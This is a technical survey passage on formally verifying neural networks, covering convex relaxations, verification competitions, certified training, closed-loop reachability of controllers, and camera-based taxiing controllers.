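*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows which continuous functions of one variable, made of finitely many straight pieces, can be computed by a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every input interval. With interval analysis, no ReLU network for the absolute value meets this requirement. For example, interval analysis of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1,1]$ gives an upper bound of 2 instead of 1, whereas the triangle relaxation is exact for this network. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation both allow an exactly analysable network for every convex function of this kind, but the triangle relaxation allows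 exponentially more such networks. With multi-neuron relaxations, a single-layer network is enough for any of these functions, convex or not.

Functions of several variables are harder to bound exactly than functions of one variable. No ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box of inputs. A developer could clip the output to make the bound exact on one chosen box, but the bound would then be loose on smaller boxes inside it.

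Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved a stronger limit for intervals in 2021. For any network that classifies three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. For any robustness radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify in a way that interval analysis can prove robust at that radius.

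In 2020 the same three researchers had proved a result that is compatible with the impossibility theorem, though it looks like the opposite. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box in the region. This network is chosen after the tolerance is set, whereas in the impossibility theorem the specification is chosen after the network, so its margin can be too thin for that network's bounds.

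Easily verified networks therefore exist for any practical tolerance, but the proof is of little help in finding them. Its construction builds the function from small cells of the input region, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does when splitting an image's input region. Zi Wang, Albarghouthi, Prakriya and Jha extended the approximation theorem to other activation functions in 2022. They also showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient procedure can build such networks in general, even from a network that is already robust.

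### Exact answers and exponential splitting

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete. The proof turns a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, and this clause becomes

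$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - x_1 - x_2 - (1 - x_3)\bigr),$$

which for inputs of 0 and 1 equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Further neurons compute an output that is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that scores 1 on every clause and 0 on this extra output exists only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem in NP.

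The theorem is about the worst case. The 2025 competition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, settled all 100 within the time limit, while PyRAT settled 59.

Branch and bound must examine more cases when its bounds are loose. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers tighten their bounds after every split to slow the growth of the search tree. If the bounds never became tight enough to close a case early, 50 unstable neurons would require about $10^{15}$ cases, which would take some 20,000 years at the rate of the β-CROWN experiment described earlier, roughly 1,800 cases a second. A verifier can therefore use the same computation for tighter relaxations or for more splits. A tighter relaxation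 takes longer on each case but may close it many splits sooner.

One of the 2025 benchmarks isolates this effect. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites an existing network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function, so the rewritten network is no less safe. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 problems and PyRAT solved 77.

### Certified training

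Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors on the training examples. Certified training draws a box around each example, computes a sound upper bound on the loss over the whole box, and reduces that bound instead. Intervals are a popular way to compute the bound because they need little computation, and training repeats the calculation millions of times. The resulting weights produce less slack, partly because more neurons keep the same sign throughout each box.

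Training a network with interval bounds lowers its accuracy. It penalises any feature that relies on one large term cancelling another, even where the cancellation is exact, so it removes useful features along with fragile ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks classify well over 95% of test images correctly. De Palma and colleagues reported one of the stronger certified-training results in 2024. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel value, their network classified about 80% of unaltered images correctly and was proven robust on about 63%. For changes of up to 8/255, those figures fell to about 53% and 35%.

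The 2025 competition's two small vision transformers give a more recent but rougher indication of the accuracy lost. They classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The first was trained on images altered by PGD, and the second also had a small interval term in its loss. The second trained against changes half as large and has a different architecture, so its higher accuracy is not evidence that interval training leaves accuracy intact. Both networks are also tiny, which explains some of the shortfall from 95%.

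Training a network to be verifiable also does not ensure that it has the property to be proved. Another 2025 benchmark has nine networks, three trained in the ordinary way and six with intervals or a related set-based method. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 22 of its 180 problems and found real violations in 131. Only 60 of the problems were on ordinary networks, so at least 71 of the 120 on specially trained networks had violations.

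### The annual competition as a measure of scale

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, is the best available record of what verification tools can do. Researchers propose benchmarks, each with its own networks, specifications and time limits, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The 2025 machines had at most one GPU, with up to 24 gigabytes of memory, and the rules allowed six hours in total for a benchmark. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or for finding a real violation, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

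Seven tools took part in the final evaluation. α,β-CROWN came first, with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 points on the 16 regular benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however many problems it leaves open, so these totals are relative. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%, but 1,080 of those came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each.

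The networks in the benchmarks differ enormously in size, and α,β-CROWN's results do not follow that order:

| 2025 benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
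| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The 18 verification problems for VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of them and found a violation in the other. When only one pixel changes, the input region is nearly a point, and most neurons keep the same sign throughout it. The verifier therefore has few cases to split, although it still has to propagate bounds through a network with 138 million parameters.

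The vision transformers have around 1,900 times fewer parameters, and α,β-CROWN left 75 of their 200 problems unsettled after 100 seconds each. In these problems, every pixel value could change by up to 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the transformers by using only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and replacing the standard layer normalisation with an operation that is easier to bound.

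The comparison is not a fair test of the two designs. The transformer team discarded images on which a simple CROWN-like method already succeeded and images where PGD found a violation, so the 62.5% success rate applies only to the harder images that remained. The VGG16 benchmark had no such filter and has only 18 problems. Properties also differ so much between benchmarks that a ranking by percentage would mean little.

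A parameter count indicates how much memory the weights need and how long one pass of bounds takes. The VGG16 result therefore shows that a current tool can carry sound bounds through a network of that size, but it gives little information about how many useful properties of the network the tool could prove. That depends more on how many inputs vary and how far, how many neurons are unstable, what other nonlinear operations there are, and how developers trained the network. The image generators also include a vision transformer, but only five inputs varied, and three tools settled every problem.

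Verification has become faster on fixed problems. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each and advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original researchers took seconds to days per problem on these networks, and some of their runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again. A team at Stony Brook University came second with vibecheck, a verifier they produced in two months using the AI programming agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD and then CROWN with optimised slopes but never splits, came ninth. This respectable result suggests that many benchmark problems do not need branch and bound.

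The new benchmarks mostly add variety rather than size. Some check whether two collision-avoidance networks behave alike, or whether an output always rises with an input. VGG16, which entered the competition in 2022, is still the largest network, and the simplified transformers are the same two as in 2025.

### Several GPUs

In an experiment in *Scaling Neural Network Verification*, an eight-layer network with 4,096 neurons per layer needed a peak of 16.7 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, though its weights fill only about half a gigabyte. The paper also compares two ways of sharing the load between two GPUs.

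In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and computes half of the large matrices. This cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a very wide network with one hidden layer. The bounds stayed sound throughout, but they were looser on deeper networks because the method used intervals for some intermediate ranges to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. When the sharing divided an MNIST network into two zones, the bounds moved by up to 5.6. With three zones they moved by up to 792, which would make almost any proof fail.

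The alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage of the weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. It gives the same bounds as a single GPU and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the saving disappeared because the optimised slopes, which the verifier keeps separately for each case in a batch, take up far more memory than the weights. For one small MNIST network, the slopes take about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights 1.5 megabytes. The paper identifies dividing the slopes across GPUs as the next step.

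*FocusBranch* (2026) instead gives each GPU its own part of the search, for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. If an attacker may choose any five pixels of an MNIST image, there are about 2.4 trillion choices, each with its own input region, so the work is easy to divide. The main experiments use four GPUs. With only one, the tool plans its search from a quarter as many samples, and its plans become less reliable.

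The size of the network determines whether memory or loose bounds limit verification more. The competition's transformers have only about 0.3 megabytes of weights, so the 75 problems went unsettled because the bounds were too loose to finish in the time allowed, not because the weights didn't fit in memory. A network with billions of parameters might not fit in a verifier's memory, and would then have to be shared across GPUs before verification could be attempted. But memory needs grow roughly in proportion to a network's width and depth, or to products of them, while the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. In that worst case, four GPUs working perfectly together can split on only two more neurons than one GPU can in the same time.

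## Controllers that act over many steps

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu uses small neural networks to advise an unmanned aircraft which way to turn. One standard verification problem is to check whether a network always commands a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Even if it does, the aircraft might collide, as Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The outcome also depends on how the aircraft responds to the command, and the network may give different advice a second later. To rule out a collision, a verifier has to follow the network and the aircraft together through many steps.

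### Reachable sets

As before, $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ the environment's response. Let $R_0$ contain every state in which the system may start, and $W$ every disturbance the analysis allows for. The states possible one step after $R_t$ are

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s), w) : s \in R_t,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

The reachable set for a horizon of $T$ steps is the union of $R_0, \dots, R_T$. An avoid property requires that this set contain no forbidden state. A reach property requires every run to enter a goal region by step $T$, which holds if the whole of $R_t$ lies inside the goal region at some step $t \le T$. Reachable sets can prove that a car arrives within ten seconds, but not that it arrives eventually, with no time limit.

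Robots often have to meet several requirements at once. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is in use, and visit the break room at least once. No finite horizon can cover the first requirement, because the robot must keep returning forever.

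Instead of computing each exact set $R_t$, an analyser computes a larger set $R^\sharp_t$ that contains it. If the bounding rules are sound, this containment holds through the last step, but any imprecision also carries forward.

### Bounding one step

The simplest way to compute $R^\sharp_{t+1}$ starts by bounding the policy's action over the current set, using the methods for a single network pass. The analyser then combines the range of actions with the range of states and disturbances to bound the environment's response, and this bound becomes the next set.

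Suppose a vehicle's position $x$, measured from a target, lies in $[-1,1]$. Each step adds the action $u$ to the position, so $x' = x + u$, and the trained network computes $u = -x/2$. The vehicle halves its distance from the target at every step. Interval bounds give $u \in [-0.5, 0.5]$, and adding this range to the range of $x$ gives $x' \in [-1.5, 1.5]$. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58, although the vehicle is within 0.001 of the target.

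The analysis fails because it allows the vehicle to be at 1 while the action is +0.5, which never happens under the policy. Controllers work by opposing deviations, so an analysis that drops the link between state and action ignores what makes the system safe. Linear bounds preserve this link, so the analyser can substitute $u = -x/2$ into the equation for the next position and get $x' = x/2$, which lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

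### How error compounds

Even with perfect bounds at each step, the choice of shape can ruin an analysis. Take the square in which both coordinates lie in $[-1,1]$, and let the system rotate every point by 45 degrees per step:

$$x_1' = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_2' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

After one step the square stands on a corner, and each coordinate reaches $\sqrt2$, so the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original square. The true set doesn't fill the four corners of this box, but the next step rotates the whole box and encloses the result in a still larger one. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, while the computed box is $(\sqrt2)^8 = 16$ times as wide as the original square.

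Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Smaller steps make it worse, because the analyser re-encloses the set more often. At one degree of rotation per step, a full turn makes the box about 480 times wider.

### Keeping the links between steps

An analyser can avoid wrapping by describing the state at step $t$ in terms of the starting state. In the rotation example, substituting the equations into one another eight times gives back $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the range is again $[-1,1]$. Ordinary zonotopes also follow this rotation exactly, because it is affine. But most vehicles have nonlinear dynamics. For example, a car's sideways movement depends on its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading.

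Several methods over-approximate the states that a controller can reach over many steps. A Taylor model represents each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the shared noise symbols, so it can represent curved sets and still cancel errors common to two variables. Tools based on linear bounds can instead join $T$ copies of the policy and environment into one computation and back-substitute the bounds from the last step to the first.

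These methods still lose precision at nonlinear operations. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point, but the analyser needs it to be accurate across the whole current set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that for many functions, no Taylor polynomial of any degree gives a useful bound once the interval exceeds a certain width. These functions include the smooth switches that some controllers use to change between modes, and the sharper the switch, the smaller that width. They replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted to the whole interval. For the function $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure was 30 million times the true width, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times the true width. The change makes no difference when the dynamics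 are polynomial, because polynomial zonotopes can then represent them without this approximation.

### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the whole closed loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, first computes a box for each step, which gives a range for every neuron and every nonlinear term in the dynamics. It encloses each nonlinear term between two linear bounds, as other verifiers do for a ReLU. If the boxes are too loose to prove the specification, CLIPPER back-substitutes through several steps at once.

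If that fails too, CLIPPER splits the problem into cases, which it can do by the sign of a neuron in any copy of the controller or by the value of a state variable at any step. For example, it might treat headings left and right of north at step 15 as separate cases. This narrows the controller's input at that step and tightens every bound on the dynamics that uses the heading. CLIPPER then recomputes the later boxes for each case.

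The experiments used 12 problems, and the specification holds in eight of them. CLIPPER proved six of the eight, and CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved five. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on a cruise-control problem that took CORA 60 seconds, but CORA was about six times faster on a simple car model called the unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the wrapping effect is the cause, since CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and the car turns as it drives. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the unicycle, while two older tools, which encode the loop as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, took about 66 minutes and four and a half hours.

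CLIPPER never split a neuron in these problems. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass, and most of the imprecision came from the car's dynamics. With the same number of cases, splitting states at intermediate steps produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume than splitting only the starting set. The experiments therefore support splitting the dynamics, but they don't show how well the method would work on a controller large enough to need neuron splits.

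### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests tools for verifying closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and JuliaReach uses Taylor models. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models of the physics with the linear bounds used in α,β-CROWN, and immrax combines similar linear bounds with interval methods.

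The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. These eight benchmarks show the range of difficulty:

| Benchmark | State variables | Starting set | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Lead car anywhere within 20 m | 5 s, 50 steps | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.05 wide in position, 0.01 in heading and speed | 10 s, 50 steps | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
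| Attitude control | 6 | 0.01 wide in every variable | 3 s, 30 steps | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it, in 3 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.8 wide in six variables | 5 s, 50 steps | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 0.3 wide in every variable | 1 s, 20 steps | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 s, JuliaReach in 14 min |
| Airplane | 12 | 1 wide in six variables | 2 s, 20 steps | Three tools found a violation |
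| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 36 m wide in position, 0.56 m/s in velocity | 40 s, 40 steps | Unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 0.1 or 0.2 wide in every variable | 10 s, 500 steps | Unknown for the full set |

The tools often returned "unknown" within seconds, so problems mostly went unsolved because the analysis was too imprecise. JuliaReach, for example, could not prove the quadrotor's specification for the full starting set, only for a set a hundredth as wide in each of the six variables, which has a trillionth of the volume.

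The docking problem has simple linear dynamics, but its specification limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. At one corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so the margin is less than 2%. JuliaReach proved the specification after halving the range of starting velocities, which removes this corner. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole by adjusting its movement every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent updates compound the error. CORA proved the CartPole specification for a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each variable, or about 2.6% of the original volume.

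Training greatly affected verification time in another benchmark, in which a robot drives around an obstacle. Two controllers had the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained on points and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

The results also depend on how the benchmark models time. Three tools proved that a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into a safe range. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as updating continuously and found a violation. All four tools proved that two controllers bring an oscillating cart to its goal in continuous time. When Akinwande and colleagues approximated the same physics in half-second steps, sampled runs missed the goal. These results don't contradict one another, because they concern different models.

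### The cruise-control benchmark

In the cruise-control problem, a car travels at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 metres behind a slightly faster car, which suddenly starts to brake. The controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons, sets the following car's acceleration every tenth of a second. For five seconds, the distance must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds:

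$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}.$$

The required distance is about 52 metres at the start. A verifier computes the range of possible values for both the actual and the required distance at every moment, and the proof succeeds if the lowest possible actual distance never falls below the highest possible required distance.

The property is easier to satisfy than it sounds. According to the benchmark's equations, the lead car travels about 21 metres less over the five seconds than it would have without braking. But it starts out faster than the following car, which would still be at least 67 metres behind at the end if it held its own speed, so a controller could ignore the lead car and still pass. The proof rules out a controller that speeds up dangerously, but it covers too short a period for a failure to brake to break the rule.

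### Collision avoidance

VerticalCAS, another benchmark in the competition, advises a pilot to climb, descend or do neither. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Every second, the network for the latest advisory scores the nine possible next advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score. If a verifier can show that the same advisory scores highest for every state in the current set, it only has to follow that advisory. Otherwise it has to follow each advisory that could score highest.

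In the test scenario, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards it. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from a short list. Suppose the distance starts at 129 feet, the pilot is descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the network immediately advises the pilot not to descend. The pilot may then accelerate upwards at $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At $7g/24$, the distances after one, two and three seconds are 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet, which is just enough. At $g/4$, they are 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, so the distance is below the 100-foot minimum after three seconds.

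The competition results fit this calculation. At 22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation for a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer. At 19.5 feet per second they proved the property for both pilots, and at the two faster rates they found violations for both.

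The specification covers every choice the pilot might make, but the tools assumed one fixed rule for choosing, so even the successful proofs don't cover pilots who vary how they choose. The violations are also less alarming than they look, because a near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well as 100 feet vertically. In the example, the aircraft are still more than 20 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the violation occurs.

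For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions. They divided these states into small cells and computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible turn. They then ran the network on those earlier states and kept only the ones where it would have commanded that turn. Repeating this either leaves no earlier states, which proves that the cell is unreachable, or leads back to aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart, which reveals a path to a near-collision.

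The method rounds the aircraft's state before giving it to the network, so every possible input can be tried and the network doesn't need to be bounded. A proof covers only the version of the system that rounds. When the proof failed, Bak and Tran used finer rounding until they found collisions that also occur in the original system. They had assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight. The networks behind the 186 ACAS Xu problems in the neural-network competition can therefore guide aircraft into a collision even under assumptions that favour the system.

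Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine forward and backward analysis in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. They compute forward from the starting states for most of the horizon, and backward from the forbidden states for the last few steps. If the forward sets contain no forbidden state and the last of them doesn't overlap any of the backward sets, the system is safe. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the backward set must instead under-approximate the states from which success is certain. On the unicycle with the largest controller, forward analysis alone took 49 minutes, while the combined method took about 6.5 minutes for each property. On the oscillating cart, an easy benchmark, the extra work made the combined method three to five times slower than forward analysis alone.

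### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof that a system is safe for five seconds doesn't show that it stays safe afterwards. To cover unlimited time, a verifier can look for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains every starting state and no forbidden one, the system is always safe. To prove that a set is invariant, the verifier only has to show that one step from any state in the set always leads to a state in the set.

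An ordinary reachability analysis may produce an invariant. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained a unicycle controller to reach a goal and stay near it. The box computed for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. Every state in the step-22 box therefore leads back into that box, so the vehicle can never leave it. The training loss encouraged this by penalising changes in the boxes from one step to the next. Without that term, the computed sets often kept growing or moved past the goal.

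A barrier function $b$ describes an invariant by a formula. It is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every forbidden state, and if it is at most 0 at one step, it is at most 0 at the next. For the rotating square, $b(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2$ works if the forbidden states are those more than 2 away from the centre. Rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so the system stays within the disc of radius $\sqrt2$ around the square. This proves the system safe at every step, whereas step-by-step boxes cause a false alarm at the second step.

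A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles towards a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. Li and colleagues show how to check such a function $V$ with α,β-CROWN. The condition cannot be strict at the target itself, where $V$ stays at zero, so the verifier allows a small tolerance. In one example it checks that

$$V(f(x,\pi(x))) < 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}$$

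for every $x$ in a box. As long as the system stays in the box, $V$ falls by almost 10% per step until it is about $10^{-5}$. The check does not prove that the system ends up exactly on the target. To make sure that it stays in the box, the verifier can restrict the guarantee to states where $V$ is below some level, chosen so that all of these states lie inside.

Developers still have to find the function. They often train it as a neural network alongside the controller, adding any violation the verifier finds to the training data. The search can use unreliable methods because the verifier checks the result, but a failed search doesn't show whether the system is safe.

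### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose actions at random, for example to be less predictable to an opponent. Such a network usually gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the system may be able to fail on almost any run. It is then more useful to ask how likely the system is to fail within $k$ steps.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper bound on this probability that holds from every starting state. For a single state $s$ that is not itself a failure, the exact probability would be

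$$P_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P_{k-1}(f(s,a)),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$. The value is 1 for any failure state, and 0 for any other state when no steps remain. There are infinitely many states, so the method collects them into groups. For each group, it bounds the probability of every action and finds another group that contains all the states to which that action could lead. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Assuming the worst permitted probabilities at every step gives the upper bound.

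Loose probability ranges compound here too. Suppose a policy takes a group's only risky action with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, that action causes a failure, and every other action leads back to the same group. Over 50 steps, the bound on the chance of failure is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. If using smaller groups lowers the upper limit to 0.002 at every step, the bound falls to 9.5%. Bacci and Parker sample states from a group to find where the policy's probabilities differ most, and split the group there. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) notes that Bacci and Parker's earlier method, MOSAIC, used an ordinary Markov decision process. That was enough for deterministic policies.

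Unlike the statistical bounds described earlier, this bound isn't calculated by counting successful trials, so it has no confidence level. It assumes that the policy observes the state exactly and that the only randomness is in the choice of action. Bacci and Parker note that the model could also include some other kinds of randomness, such as actions that sometimes fail.

### How the cost grows

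Splitting more state variables multiplies the number of boxes to analyze. Cutting each of the quadrotor's 12 variables into eight pieces would make about 69 billion boxes. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 because it cut only four of the variables, three into eight pieces and one into two. In the FABRIC experiments, forward analysis took 2 to 3 seconds for 20 steps of the four-variable cart, but around two hours for 10 steps of the six-variable attitude problem.

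With step-by-step boxes, the work grows in proportion to the number of steps in the horizon, but the error can grow exponentially. Back-substituting from every step to the start keeps more precision, but step $t$ requires a pass through $t$ copies of the system. That adds up to 1,275 copies for 50 steps and 125,250 for 500. Tools therefore often divide a long horizon into shorter stretches and accept some loss of precision where the stretches meet. On the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues used four stretches of ten steps and one of seven, followed by three steps of backward analysis.

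Network size has mattered less in these problems. In the same experiments, the largest controllers had four times as many neurons as the smallest. Forward analysis of the unicycle took 2.2 times as long with the largest controller, but on the attitude problem the difference was only 3%. But all of these networks are small and have few inputs, and the results could differ for controllers with many more unstable neurons. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the results barely changed apart from some faster running times. They suggest that future competitions include larger networks, more complicated dynamics and harder specifications.

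## Agents that act on camera images

The controllers in the closed-loop benchmarks receive exact positions and speeds, but a robot or car often has to estimate these from camera images. Most certificates for vision networks prove only local robustness, so a developer could collect thousands of them without showing that a vehicle using the network is safe.

### Why robustness is not safety

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. A network looks at images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error $\theta$, in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle once a second:

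$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the estimates. The runway ends 10 metres to either side of the centreline.

A robustness certificate for this network would cover only small changes to chosen images, and the aircraft's camera will capture images outside those ranges. When the sun comes out, almost every pixel brightens by far more than the usual limits of 2/255 or 8/255. Raising the limit doesn't help, because if every pixel could change by half the brightness range, the allowed changes could turn any chosen image into the same uniformly grey one. The network can't give that grey image the right answer for two chosen images whose correct answers differ. Katz and colleagues add that pixel noise doesn't represent changes such as skid marks, and that specifying the inputs directly would mean defining every combination of pixels that looks like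 a runway.

Even inside a certified region, small errors can add up. The network's estimates are numerical, so almost any change to an image shifts them a little, and a certificate can only limit the shift. If the network reads the heading 3 degrees too high, in one second the error turns the aircraft by 1.3 degrees and moves it about 6 centimetres sideways. If the error persists, the aircraft settles where the two terms of the steering rule cancel, which is $0.44 \times 3 / 0.74 \approx 1.8$ metres from the centreline. Errors that vary from one image to the next can do more damage. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, found sequences of image disturbances that steered the aircraft off the runway. The network was more vulnerable in the gaps between the dashes of the centreline.

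A large error can be harmless if it is brief. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and the network misjudges its position by 10 metres, half the width of the runway, in a single image. The aircraft turns by about 7 degrees over the next second, but the later estimates are right and the rule steers it back. Under the benchmark's equations, it stays within about 1.1 metres of the centreline. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that because physical systems change smoothly, an analysis of the whole system can tolerate occasional misreadings that would fail a robustness check.

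Local robustness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the vehicle's safety. A safety proof has to cover the closed loop, which here includes the camera.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

With a camera in the loop, the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(h(s_t, e_t))),$$

where $h$ turns the state $s_t$ and the surrounding conditions $e_t$, such as light and weather, into an image. An analyser can work with $f$ and with the weights of $\pi$, but nobody has a formula for $h$. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, construct a mapping from states to images out of geometric transformations that a verifier can bound. In complicated scenes, as Katz and colleagues note, an exact geometric mapping often does not exist.

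Katz and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network $g$ that produces images like those in its training set. Its inputs are the state and two latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. The training set was 10,000 flight-simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the latent variables are meant to capture changes along that stretch, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The controller alone has 128 inputs, one for each pixel of an 8 × 16 greyscale image. When the generator and controller are joined, the combined network has only four inputs, few enough for reachable-set methods to handle.

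The researchers made two further changes for the proof. They trained a small ReLU network to imitate the original generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original's design. They also cut the range of each latent variable from $[-1,1]$ to $[-0.8,0.8]$, because images near the ends of the range often contained artefacts.

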